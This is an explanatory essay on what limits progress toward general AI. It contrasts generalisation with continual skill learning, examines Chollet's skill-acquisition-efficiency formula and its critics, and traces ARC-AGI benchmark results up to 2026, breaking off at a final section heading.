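# What limits progress towards general AI: solving new problems or acquiring new skills

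## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across the whole range of mental work. Some researchers expect it later than the AI companies do. They mostly agree that today's systems lack something, but disagree about what. One camp thinks the systems struggle with problems unlike those they were trained on. Another thinks they cannot learn a skill and retain it. The two views are easy to confuse because, in people, the abilities to solve new problems and to acquire skills tend to occur together.

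Someone can be good at solving new problems but bad at acquiring new skills. Suppose an insurance firm hires two claims handlers, Anna and Ben. On her first morning, Anna opens a file that fits none of the firm's categories: a neighbour's drone has set fire to a barn, and a different company insured the drone. She works out a fair settlement from what she knows about contracts and from two old files. Ben would have passed the file to his manager, but after six months he is much better at the job than when he started. He has learned which builders inflate their quotes and which of his manager's rules allow exceptions, and he no longer makes his early mistakes. If Anna forgets each day's work overnight, she will still handle unfamiliar files better than Ben, but the firm may prefer to keep him.

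### Solving a new problem

Anna's talent is generalisation, the ability to perform well on problems that differ from the ones a person or system has learned from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) set out four degrees of it. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. An image classifier that has trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, and then sorts fresh ones, shows local generalisation, since it handles new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract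 features with anything met before, and the only cases he could name were humans and possibly some other species. He thought that even the most advanced AI of 2019 arguably fell short of the broad level. Much of the present argument is about where the models of 2026 belong on this scale.

Chollet distinguishes between two meanings of a "new" problem: it may be new only to the system, or new to its developers as well. An engineer may study a type of puzzle and write a program that uses a trick for solving it. The program will then do well on puzzles it has never processed, but the engineer did the generalising. Language models raise a similar worry, since a problem that seems new to the person posing it can closely resemble hundreds in the model's training data.

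Recombination is one way of generalising, in which a system solves a new problem by combining known operations or ideas in a new way, as Anna did with contract law and two old files. It deserves its own name because a system can fail on a new problem either because it lacks an operation or idea it needs, or because it has them all but doesn't find the right combination. More knowledge helps with the first kind of failure but may not help with the second.

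### Acquiring a new skill

Acquiring a skill means gaining a new ability, and people use the phrase in two senses. Within-task learning means working out the rules of a new task from a few examples or actions and using them in that task. Continual learning means retaining what one learned in earlier tasks and using it in later ones, over days or months. Ben's six months are an example of continual learning, while Anna can only learn within a task because she forgets overnight.

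A system can be strong in one of these abilities and have almost none of the other. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each, following a standard theory of human cognition. One is "on-the-spot reasoning", which includes inferring an unstated rule from feedback, and another is long-term memory storage. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got seven points for on-the-spot reasoning and zero for memory storage. That model is now well behind the frontier, so its scores are no guide to current systems, but they show how much the two abilities can differ within one system.

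Much apparent disagreement comes from this double meaning. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks descended from puzzles that Chollet designed, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on small games that came without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's own memory features switched on, on 96% of levels the model needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. This result can be right even if the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is also right, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), that models cannot learn on the job. The foundation measured learning inside one game, while Patel had in mind an employee who has absorbed his preferences after half a year.

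Speed of learning is separate from retention. A system might remember everything it learns and still need ten thousand insurance claims to learn what Ben learns from thirty. Someone who says that models "can't learn" could mean that they learn too slowly, that they forget, or that they never work out the rule.

### How a language model learns

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. In the first and largest phase of training, the developer's software adjusts the weights until the model predicts human-written text well. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A practice task with automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment.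 *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, according to Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, nothing the model reads or hears from its users becomes part of it.

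A language model can still adapt without any change to its weights, because everything in its context (the text it is currently working from) affects what it does next. Given three examples of a firm's letters, it will usually write a fourth in the same style. Researchers call this in-context learning. The context is limited in size, and once the examples drop out of it, they no longer affect what the model writes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to long-term memory loss.

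Software around the model can partly make up for this. A harness is the program that passes observations to a model, carries out the actions it chooses and controls what information the model has from earlier steps. The harness can save notes at the end of a session and put them back into the context at the start of the next, roughly as if Anna kept a diary and read it every morning.

Researchers disagree about whether a diary is enough. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that context alone is not sufficient as tasks get longer, and that stores of saved documents also get worse as stale entries crowd out useful ones and the system becomes less able to pick the relevant page. The alternative, which is possible in principle, is to keep changing the model's weights after release. Mint describes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in June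 2025, in which models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their own weights. A small model that had solved none of the puzzles in a test set then solved over 70% of them. But a set of puzzles is very different from six months in an office, and developers still release their main models with fixed weights.

Current models learn within a task mostly in context. Continual learning has been harder to provide because it needs either notes or new weights.

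### Testing a claim about a bottleneck

In this debate, a bottleneck is the capacity whose improvement would bring AGI closest if the others stayed as they are. Calling a capacity the bottleneck is a claim about cause and effect. A list of things that models do badly does not establish it, because a model may be bad at many things that hardly matter. Researchers could support the claim with an experiment in which they improve or remove one capacity, hold the others fixed and record what changes.

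A clean example of the method comes from Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*. They give a system a long series of small grid puzzles in which the same rules come back after gaps, each time with a fresh grid, and charge it for every wrong answer and every worked example it asks for. Then they run the same system on the same puzzles with its memory wiped before each one. If the wiped system spends a share U₀ of its budget on a later test, and the system with memory spends U, then the share that memory saved is

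S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

A score of zero means that memory made no difference, and a score of one means that the system no longer needed any feedback. Only the memory differs between the two runs, so any saving in feedback comes from memory rather than the model's prior ability. On new examples of rules it had already seen, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) that kept its own notes made no measurable saving. GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% when it had expert instructions to store and reuse one program per rule. The small model evidently lacked something more important than permission to keep notes.

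Other comparisons come close to this standard without being designed for it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. One lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. At the highest reasoning setting the score went from 62.7% to 98.6%. The weights were the same in both runs, so most of what had been missing was a better way of holding on to work already done within a game. (The second harness changes two things at once, so the comparison cannot say how much each contributed.)

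Similarly, weak perception can look like weak reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the problems as text descriptions instead of images. The logic of the problems was the same, so anyone who had treated the image scores as a measure of reasoning would have identified the wrong bottleneck.

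All of these experiments show what limits a score on a particular test, which is much narrower than what limits progress to AGI. Nobody can increase "continual learning" by a fixed amount in a frontier model while holding everything else constant. The capacities also interact. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. If so, improving any other capacity won't help until the weakest one improves. Yet they also describe models using a very long context as a substitute for memory, a "capability contortion" that they think is impractical over weeks or months. To the extent that such substitutes work, a weak capacity need not be a bottleneck.

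A limit on what a model can do is also different from a limit on how useful it is. Forgetful Anna can settle any single claim, but she cannot become someone the firm relies on. Patel's complaint about models is largely about usefulness in this sense. Conversely, a model that learns nothing on the job may be very useful if its developer has already trained it on everything the job involves. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their scores measure cognitive abilities and do not directly predict automation.

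### Two definitions of AGI

Which limit matters most depends on the goal. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates this wording to 2018 and reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. The Charter's definition depends only on how well a system performs, regardless of how it acquired its abilities, so a developer could in theory meet it by training a model on one occupation after another until most of them were covered.

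ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". A model trained on one occupation after another would not count, however well it performed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data.

Suppose a company builds a model that does nine jobs in ten better than people do, after enormous amounts of practice on each, and that needs just as much practice to learn the tenth. By OpenAI's definition the company has probably built AGI and slow learning was not the bottleneck, while by ARC Prize's definition slow learning is still the obstacle. A system that can learn anything as fast as a bright school-leaver, but has so far learned very little, would meet ARC Prize's definition but not OpenAI's, because it could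 not yet outperform people at most work. ARC Prize's definition also does not specify how long a skill has to last, so it is unclear whether Anna would qualify.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how loosely people use the term AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that future observers might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Business Standard. ARC Prize, which had just published the model's near-perfect game scores, wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games, unlike the real world, have closed rules and fixed goals.

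### The main accounts

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, emphasises generalisation. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Patel emphasises continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott took a similar view in October 2025, expecting ordinary research to close most of the other gaps but continual learning to need a breakthrough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

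In the newest account, none of these is the main obstacle. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who says the remaining gaps are no longer in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Much of what Ben learned in his six months was know-how of this kind, so Wang's view may be closer to Patel's than it sounds.

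ARC Prize's position covers several of the capacities. It says AI systems have struggled with, among other things, generalising from a few examples and applying known concepts in new contexts, which is close to recombination. This position is based on Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills.

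## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficient skill acquisition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, and he proposed a formula for measuring intelligence more directly. The formula includes both generalisation and learning, so we can use it to ask precisely how the two are related.

### How skill can be bought

A person's skill at chess is decent evidence of a good mind. People start life with roughly the same mental equipment and have limited time to practice, so someone who gets very good at chess probably learned it efficiently and would learn other things well too. Some researchers once expected the same of machines, assuming that a program could play chess well only if it had the many mental abilities people use to play it. But the search algorithm that made chess programs strong is of little use for anything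 unlike chess, according to the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*.

Chollet argues that we can infer intelligence from skill only because people learn under limits, which a developer can remove for a program. Developers can write their own knowledge of the task into the program or give it as much practice as they can afford. In the extreme case, a program that stores the right answer to every question it will ever face would have perfect skill but no intelligence. Chollet says these shortcuts let developers "buy" skill, and ARC Prize still uses the word.

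OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows how much training can go into reaching a high level of skill. It trained for 45,000 years of game time, while professional players need less than ten years, according to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*. At first it beat its human opponents, but they could beat it after a few days of practice. Someone who saw only the first matches would have thought the system was at least as good as the humans at learning Dota.

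Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accept Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. They argue that a skill works only under the conditions it was created for, and that everyday tasks keep producing unfamiliar ones, so no stock of skills, however large, could amount to AGI. But they grant that skill can fully replace intelligence wherever all the conditions are known. How much their argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often unfamiliar conditions arise. If the insurance firm gets one claim for a burning drone a year, a model with skill alone could settle nearly all the others. Chollet's point holds however rare such cases are, because it concerns whether a high score is evidence of intelligence.

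### The formula

Chollet's measure asks how efficiently a system gains skills across a chosen set of tasks, given what it knew at the start, what it learned from in training and how far the test departs from that training. With the subscripts removed, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p · GD / (P + E) ]

and its parts are as follows.

- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which the average runs. A system has no intelligence score in general, only a score for a stated scope.
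- **Skill threshold** (θ) is the level of performance that counts as having learned the task.
- **Value** (ω) is a weight for how much it matters to reach that threshold on this task. Someone has to choose it.
- **Curriculum** is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. Several curricula may lead to the same skill, so the sum Σ runs over all those that succeed, each weighted by its probability p.
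- **Generalisation difficulty** (GD) is the share of the solution that the best solution to the training situations does not already supply.
- **Priors** (P) are the share of the solution that the system had before training began.
- **Experience** (E) is the amount of relevant new information that the system received in training, on the same scale.

To put the last three on one scale, Chollet needed to measure how much of a solution something supplies. He used algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A very short program can print "01" a thousand times. A program that prints the results of a thousand coin flips usually has to contain the whole list, so it is about as long as the list.

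The solution to a task, in this scheme, is the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold in the final test. To find the generalisation difficulty, take the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations and ask how much someone would have to add to it to get a program that passes the test:

GD = H(test solution, given the training solution) / H(test solution)

Here H stands for the length of the shortest program. If the test solution is 1,000 characters long, and someone who already has the training solution must still write 600, the difficulty is 0.6. Chollet's stricter version also gives that person the system's starting state, so anything the developers foresaw and built in does not count as generalisation by the system.

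Experience is the least obvious of the three. Chollet measures it by adding up, over each step of training, how much the new data could shorten the work the system has left, given its state at that moment. Irrelevant data adds nothing, and neither does repeating something the system has already absorbed. But if the system failed to absorb a lesson the first time, the same lesson counts again. A slow learner's total can therefore exceed one, which means it received more information than a whole solution contains before it had the solution.

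### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Two programs learn a card game by playing it with two players and seeing the score after each hand. They then take a test in which four people play. A program that has mastered the two-player game contains 40% of what it takes to pass, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. Both programs know something about cards from the start, and this supplies 0.2 of the solution. Both end up passing the test at the same level. (To keep the sum short, set the value and the threshold to one and assume that only one curriculum is possible.)

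The fast learner's experience is counted as 0.1 because it takes in each lesson the first time, while the slow learner's is counted as 1.0 because it needs the same lessons repeated many times.

Fast learner: 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.1) = 2

Slow learner: 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5

Their skill is equal, but on this task the fast learner is four times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

Now suppose the test is just more of the two-player game. The training solution already solves it, so the difficulty is almost zero (not exactly zero, because an instruction to copy the training solution takes a few characters). The ratio is therefore almost zero too, and the task adds almost nothing to either program's score, even if one of them learned the game from a single hand. Playing chess against familiar opponents or sorting more photographs like those in the training set adds very little for the same reason.

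A developer might try to improve the result by letting the fast learner practise the four-player game as well. Most of the test solution now comes directly from training, so the difficulty drops to, say, 0.05, while experience rises to 0.8. The score falls from 2 to 0.05 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.05. The program may well play better than before, but its measured intelligence is lower because the extra training data reduced the difficulty and increased the experience.

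### Generalisation and learning in one fraction

Chollet's definition divides generalisation difficulty by the information the system used, from priors and experience. The claims that models generalise poorly and that they learn inefficiently are therefore about two parts of the same quantity.

They may even be describing the same observation. Suppose an examiner stops both card programs after 0.1 of experience and gives them the four-player test. The fast learner passes and the slow learner fails, so the examiner reports that the slow learner generalises badly. A second examiner lets both programs practise until they pass and reports that the slow learner needs ten times as much experience. Both examiners are describing the same weakness, but the first fixed the amount of experience and the second fixed the standard of performance. This difference could explain some of the disagreement about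 what models lack.

Continual learning fits Chollet's definition less neatly. Each task has a training phase and then a test, and the formula does not account for whether the system still has the skill a month later. Anna, the claims handler, forgets everything overnight, but this does not lower her score on any file she opens and closes in one day. Ben scores lower than one might expect. When he opens a new file, what he has learned about crooked builders over six months counts among his priors, which lower his score because they are in the denominator.

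One could repair this by treating the whole job as a single task with a six-month curriculum. Ben's knowledge of builders would then be experience gained within the task, and Anna's forgetting would count heavily against her, because she would need every lesson again each morning. Chollet's definition permits this because it leaves the choice of tasks open, but that choice then determines whether continual learning matters at all. The definition brings together generalisation and within-task learning, but the tasks must be as long as jobs for it to cover the complaint that models cannot learn on the job.

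### Whether anyone can calculate it

The strongest technical criticism comes from the logician Yuri Gurevich, who points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. No program can take an arbitrary string and return the length of the shortest program that produces it, or even guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the right one. Since every term in Chollet's fraction is a ratio of such lengths, nobody can calculate a real system's score.

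Gurevich's second objection is that the difficulty ratio depends on the programming language. The length of the shortest program varies between languages. Mathematicians usually ignore this because switching languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but a fixed amount can change a ratio enormously. Take a task where the top of the ratio is 1 and the bottom is 100. The ratio is 0.01, which means the task requires hardly any generalisation. In another language, where every program is a million characters longer, the ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly one, which would suggest that the task requires almost nothing but generalisation.

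The language problem looks manageable, because the second language is deliberately perverse. Gurevich also concedes that people could in principle agree on a single language with as little as possible built in. Uncomputability has no such fix, but Gurevich doesn't think the formalism is important to Chollet's approach, and says that researchers generally use this branch of mathematics as inspiration rather than literally. Chollet also conceded in his paper that his ARC puzzles, the test he published with the definition, did not quantify generalisation difficulty.

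The formula is therefore useful mainly as a list of what a fair comparison has to control. When two systems reach the same score, the relevant differences are what each knew beforehand, how much relevant data each received and how far the test was from its training. Researchers can often rank systems on these points without exact measurements, as with the 45,000 years of Dota. Ranking is much harder when one system has less experience and the other has fewer priors, because the answer depends on quantities nobody can calculate.

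### Whether it measures intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that defining intelligence as learning efficiency does not fit the word's ordinary meaning well. Children learn better than adults, he says, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. He also says it would already put AI systems far ahead of humans, because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points quickly. The second objection does not apply to Chollet's version of the definition, in which needing more relevant data lowers efficiency and time is not a factor.

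The objection about children is stronger. If a child and an adult reach the same level at a new card game after the same number of hands, the adult probably started with more relevant knowledge and so scores lower on Chollet's definition. One could accept this result, since the child needed less prior knowledge to reach that level, but it differs from how most people use the word "intelligent".

Chen also objects that people do not learn at a constant rate. One student may learn 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly but later learns faster than the first, so it is unclear which is more intelligent. Chollet's formula partly answers this by comparing learners at a stated skill threshold. The first student may well rank higher if the threshold is 90%, and the second if it is 99%. This removes the contradiction, but whoever sets the threshold can sometimes decide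 the ranking.

Gurevich put the general worry to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. He thought it difficult to argue that any model matches the broad everyday concept of intelligence. This difficulty matters less for an argument about AGI, because whether a machine can learn as much as a person from as little experience is a good question even if "intelligence" is the wrong name for that ability.

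### The choice of human-like priors

A fair comparison of learning needs some control over what the learners already know. ARC Prize follows Chollet in limiting its tasks to core knowledge, the basic mental systems that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. The idea comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The version that Gurevich quotes has four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. A puzzle about objects that move until they hit something should be fair to everyone, whereas one that relies on written English would penalise a person who speaks only Korean or a machine that has never processed English.

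The choice of human priors is open to question. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* calls the two-dimensional grids of the ARC puzzles anthropocentric, because a grid suits human eyes and a plain list would be more natural as a logical object. The same post illustrates how specific human abilities are. People are good at spotting the shortest path through a set of points and terrible at spotting the longest, although the two problems are nearly the same for a computer.

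Chollet accepted the charge. He wrote that AI research should aim at "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", and that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Part of the case for this aim comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which Pfister and Jud cite. These show that, averaged over all possible optimisation problems, every algorithm does equally well. One system can therefore be better than another only on some subset of problems, and it gets that advantage from assumptions about what those problems are like. So a test of intelligence has to favour some assumptions, and human ones are a sensible choice if the goal is a machine that can do what people do. This makes the test anthropocentric, as Chen says, but that suits AGI because it is an anthropocentric goal.

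A more practical difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the priors. Pfister and Jud point out that several ARC puzzles need the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, which Chollet's list does not mention. It is also unclear which ideas derived from the listed priors should count as priors themselves. Addition is on the list, multiplication follows from addition, and division follows from multiplication. Division can then be used to define prime numbers, which few people would call inborn. Chollet himself had warned that the puzzles might not capture core knowledge well.

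Restricting puzzles to core knowledge also controls only what a puzzle requires, not what the solver already knows. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, perhaps including thousands of similar puzzles, so ARC Prize's claim that the restriction "ensures" that success reflects the ability to learn and generalise is too strong. In the formula, the restriction keeps the necessary P small, but the actual P of a frontier model is large and unknown.

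### The missing cost of computing

The fraction does not include the amount of computation used. A system that finds the rule immediately from three examples gets the same score as one that tests a billion rules against those examples until one fits.

The gap matters most for recombination. Suppose that solving a puzzle takes five operations in the right order, chosen from a library of 100 that the system already has. There are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences, but ten digits, two for each operation, are enough to specify the right one. Because the solution is so short given the library, the task involves hardly any generalisation under the stricter version of generalisation difficulty. Finding the solution may still take an enormous search. Algorithmic complexity measures only the length of the answer, so the formula leaves out almost all of the search, which is most of what recombination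 involves.

Pfister and Jud think this is how OpenAI's o3 got its high score on the ARC puzzles in late 2024, by trying out combinations at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Chollet had foreseen the general issue. His paper concentrated on efficiency with information but named computing, time, energy and risk as other resources that a version of the measure could include. Adding a computing term to the denominator would be easy, but there is no obvious way to decide how much computing is worth one extra example, especially as computing keeps getting cheaper while rare events at an insurance firm don't become more common.

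### Aptitude for one class of puzzle

Nobody can calculate the formula, so researchers use the ARC benchmarks instead, and the results depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. Aguilera Briones (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. In his view, the sharpest criticism of Chollet's definition is that it ties general intelligence to a specific class of abstraction puzzle, and so risks measuring only aptitude for those puzzles. He finds it reasonable for defenders to reply that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so failure indicates a real gap rather than a narrow blind spot.

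This answer works better for failures than for successes. A system that cannot do a wide range of things that ordinary people find easy is missing something, but one that can may succeed because of the test's format. According to Pfister and Jud, every original ARC puzzle requires the solver to combine operations from a small, fixed set, and lets the solver check any candidate rule against the examples before answering. Someone who has to decide how to frame a problem, or who gets only one attempt at something irreversible, has neither advantage. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* adds that a benchmark score does not show what caused it.

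The puzzles draw on a small set of known concepts, so that 2025 paper says it is plausible that people did the reasoning and the model only reported the result. This applies Chollet's concern about skill that comes from built-in knowledge or extensive training data to his own test.

Most of this criticism concerns the benchmark, not the definition, since the formula works for any scope of tasks. Chollet never claimed that the puzzles were enough. When o3 got its high score, he wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI" and proposed a harder version. The newest benchmark in the series, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), widens the class of tasks considerably: the system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal for itself. The paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that makes new versions necessary. Aguilera Briones approves of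 the public way in which ARC Prize moved from the first version to the second, but notes that scores on different versions are not directly comparable.

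## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: solving new puzzles by combining known operations

Each puzzle in the first two ARC benchmarks usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and fill in the answer cell by cell. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

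*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes one of these puzzles. The first grid of each pair has three pink rectangles on a cyan background, some with holes. In the second grid, every rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and the holes are yellow. There are only two worked pairs. One rectangle has a hole in the first pair, two have holes in the second, and all three have holes in the new grid. A solver who concludes from the first pair that exactly one hole should turn yellow has to reject that rule after seeing the second.

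The rule is to find the pink shapes, colour the cells just outside each one green, and colour the cells inside each hole yellow. Someone who has done a few dozen ARC puzzles has probably used each of these steps before, but not all of them together.

### How well people do

*ARC-AGI-3* puts the average human time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The second figure may be too high, since *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.7 minutes, or about 160 seconds. Times also varied widely, from about a minute and a half at the 10th percentile to about twenty minutes at the 90th, according to *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the same human data.

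ARC Prize describes both versions as fully solvable by people, which is true of people collectively. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, states that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version and between them solved every one. A much larger group did worse on the public training puzzles, averaging 59.9% accuracy on a single attempt, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026).

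For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 volunteers in a conference room in 90-minute sessions and paid them extra for each correct answer. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final test sets, and at least two solved it. People succeeded in 66% or 75% of attempts at these puzzles, depending on how the results are averaged. So nobody has shown that a single person can solve them all, and a model that scores above 90% does better than the average volunteer. Occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles made no clear difference to performance, which fits the claim that the puzzles need little specialised knowledge.

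### The recombination account

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that solving a new puzzle requires a stock of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program. He thought that language models had more than enough functions. In his view, a model learns millions of small programs from its training data, and a prompt makes it fetch and run one. This works for any task that resembles the training data, but it fails on a puzzle that needs a program the model has never stored.

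A small set of operations, when combined, can solve all 400 training puzzles. Michael Hodel, a researcher in Zurich, wrote a library of 160 basic functions that do things like mirror a grid, replace one colour with another or find a group of cells, and used them to write a working program for each puzzle. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes how he then used the library to build Re-ARC, which generates new examples of every training puzzle and checks that they are valid.

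The puzzles are hard even when the functions are known, because there are so many ways to combine them. There are 160⁴, or about 655 million, programs that apply four functions in a row. Most puzzles need more than four. The median program that Hodel uses to check examples calls 18 functions, and 160¹⁸ is about 5 × 10³⁹. These counts are rough, because some functions cannot follow others (one produces a number where the next needs a grid), while many need further choices, such as which colour to fill. LeGris and colleagues counted the possibilities for a much smaller problem by trying every rewrite of a single line in the correct programs for the training puzzles. There were more than 16 million rewrites, or about 40,000 per program.

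A person looking at pink rectangles with green borders doesn't consider rotating the grid. Most of the skill is in ignoring nearly all of the possible combinations of operations. A solver that had every operation but no sense of what to try would be stuck.

This account explains less about where the operations come from. Hodel designed his functions using the training puzzles. *CodeIt* (2024) reports that the winner of the first ARC competition drew on the public evaluation puzzles as well. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes two hand-designed libraries that could not express enough of the puzzles in a later training set of 1,000. The team then had Gemini 3.1 Pro identify the main concepts in all 1,000 and used those concepts to help build a library of 91 functions. Finding good operations takes work, and a solver that lacks the concept of "enclosed" will not gain it by combining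 its other operations more cleverly.

### From brute force to o3

The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written functions and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the private puzzles were each solved by at least one 2020 entry, mostly using variations of the same brute-force search. Success on those puzzles is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because brute-force search uses very little guidance about what to try.

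Language models did worse than this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, even though developers increased the scale of such models more than 10,000-fold in between. The models evidently needed something other than more ordinary knowledge.

In 2024 the best competition entries used test-time training. Before answering, the system turns the puzzle's own examples into practice exercises, for instance by rotating or recolouring them, and adjusts its weights on those exercises. This within-task learning takes place in the weights rather than the context. The prize-winning team, the ARChitects, reached 53.5% on the private puzzles.

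In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With six attempts at each puzzle, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. (ARC Prize has changed its estimate of o3's cost more than once, so other sources give different figures.) Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. The published totals work out to about 55,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per attempt in both runs, so the extra twelve points came from making many more attempts of the same average length and choosing among them.

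Chollet thought o3 was doing the recombination that earlier models could not do. On his account, a chain of reasoning is a program written in ordinary language, and o3 searches through many possible chains, perhaps with a second model rating how promising they look, until it finds one that fits the puzzle. He noted that a computer can run a program written in code and check the result, but another model has to evaluate a chain of reasoning in words, and its evaluation may be wrong when the puzzle is unusual.

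Chollet said he was speculating, and others disagreed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that o1 and o3 could each be a single language model producing text in the normal way, with no separate search. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* also quotes an OpenAI researcher who called o1, the model before o3, "just an LLM trained with RL". If Chollet was right, a search procedure around the model did much of the combining, whereas if Lambert was right, reinforcement learning had taught the model itself to combine operations as it produced text, which would be the bigger change. OpenAI has published too little about o3 to determine which explanation is correct.

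### The second version

Chollet wrote that o3 had fixed language models' inability to recombine what they know. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, made that claim look premature.

ARC Prize designed its puzzles to require several interacting rules. In one puzzle, the solver stacks shapes at the sides of the grid, and the colour of each shape's outline determines which side it goes to. In another, the solver gives each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In others, the solver has to place each object before they can tell where the next one goes.

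By May 2025 the released version of o3, which OpenAI confirmed was different from the preview, had scored 53% on the first version at medium effort and 3.0% on the second. The ARChitects' program scored 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The format and the core knowledge were the same as before, so the likeliest reason for the drop is that a solver had to combine more things at once. (The grids were also larger and had more objects, so some of the drop may come from having more to keep track of.)

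Scores on the second version then rose faster than they ever had on the first. In the table, competition results are from the private puzzles, and the other ARC Prize results are from a separate hidden set. The table includes costs where ARC Prize has published them. The last row is OpenAI's own figure.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, brute-force search | about 20% | – | – |
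| Late 2024 | ARChitects, test-time training | 53.5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – | $4,560 |
| May 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | – | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | – | 54% | $31 |
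| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 95.0% | – |

Claude Opus 5 also scored highly on ARC-AGI-2, later in the same month as GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4%.

### Did the models learn to recombine?

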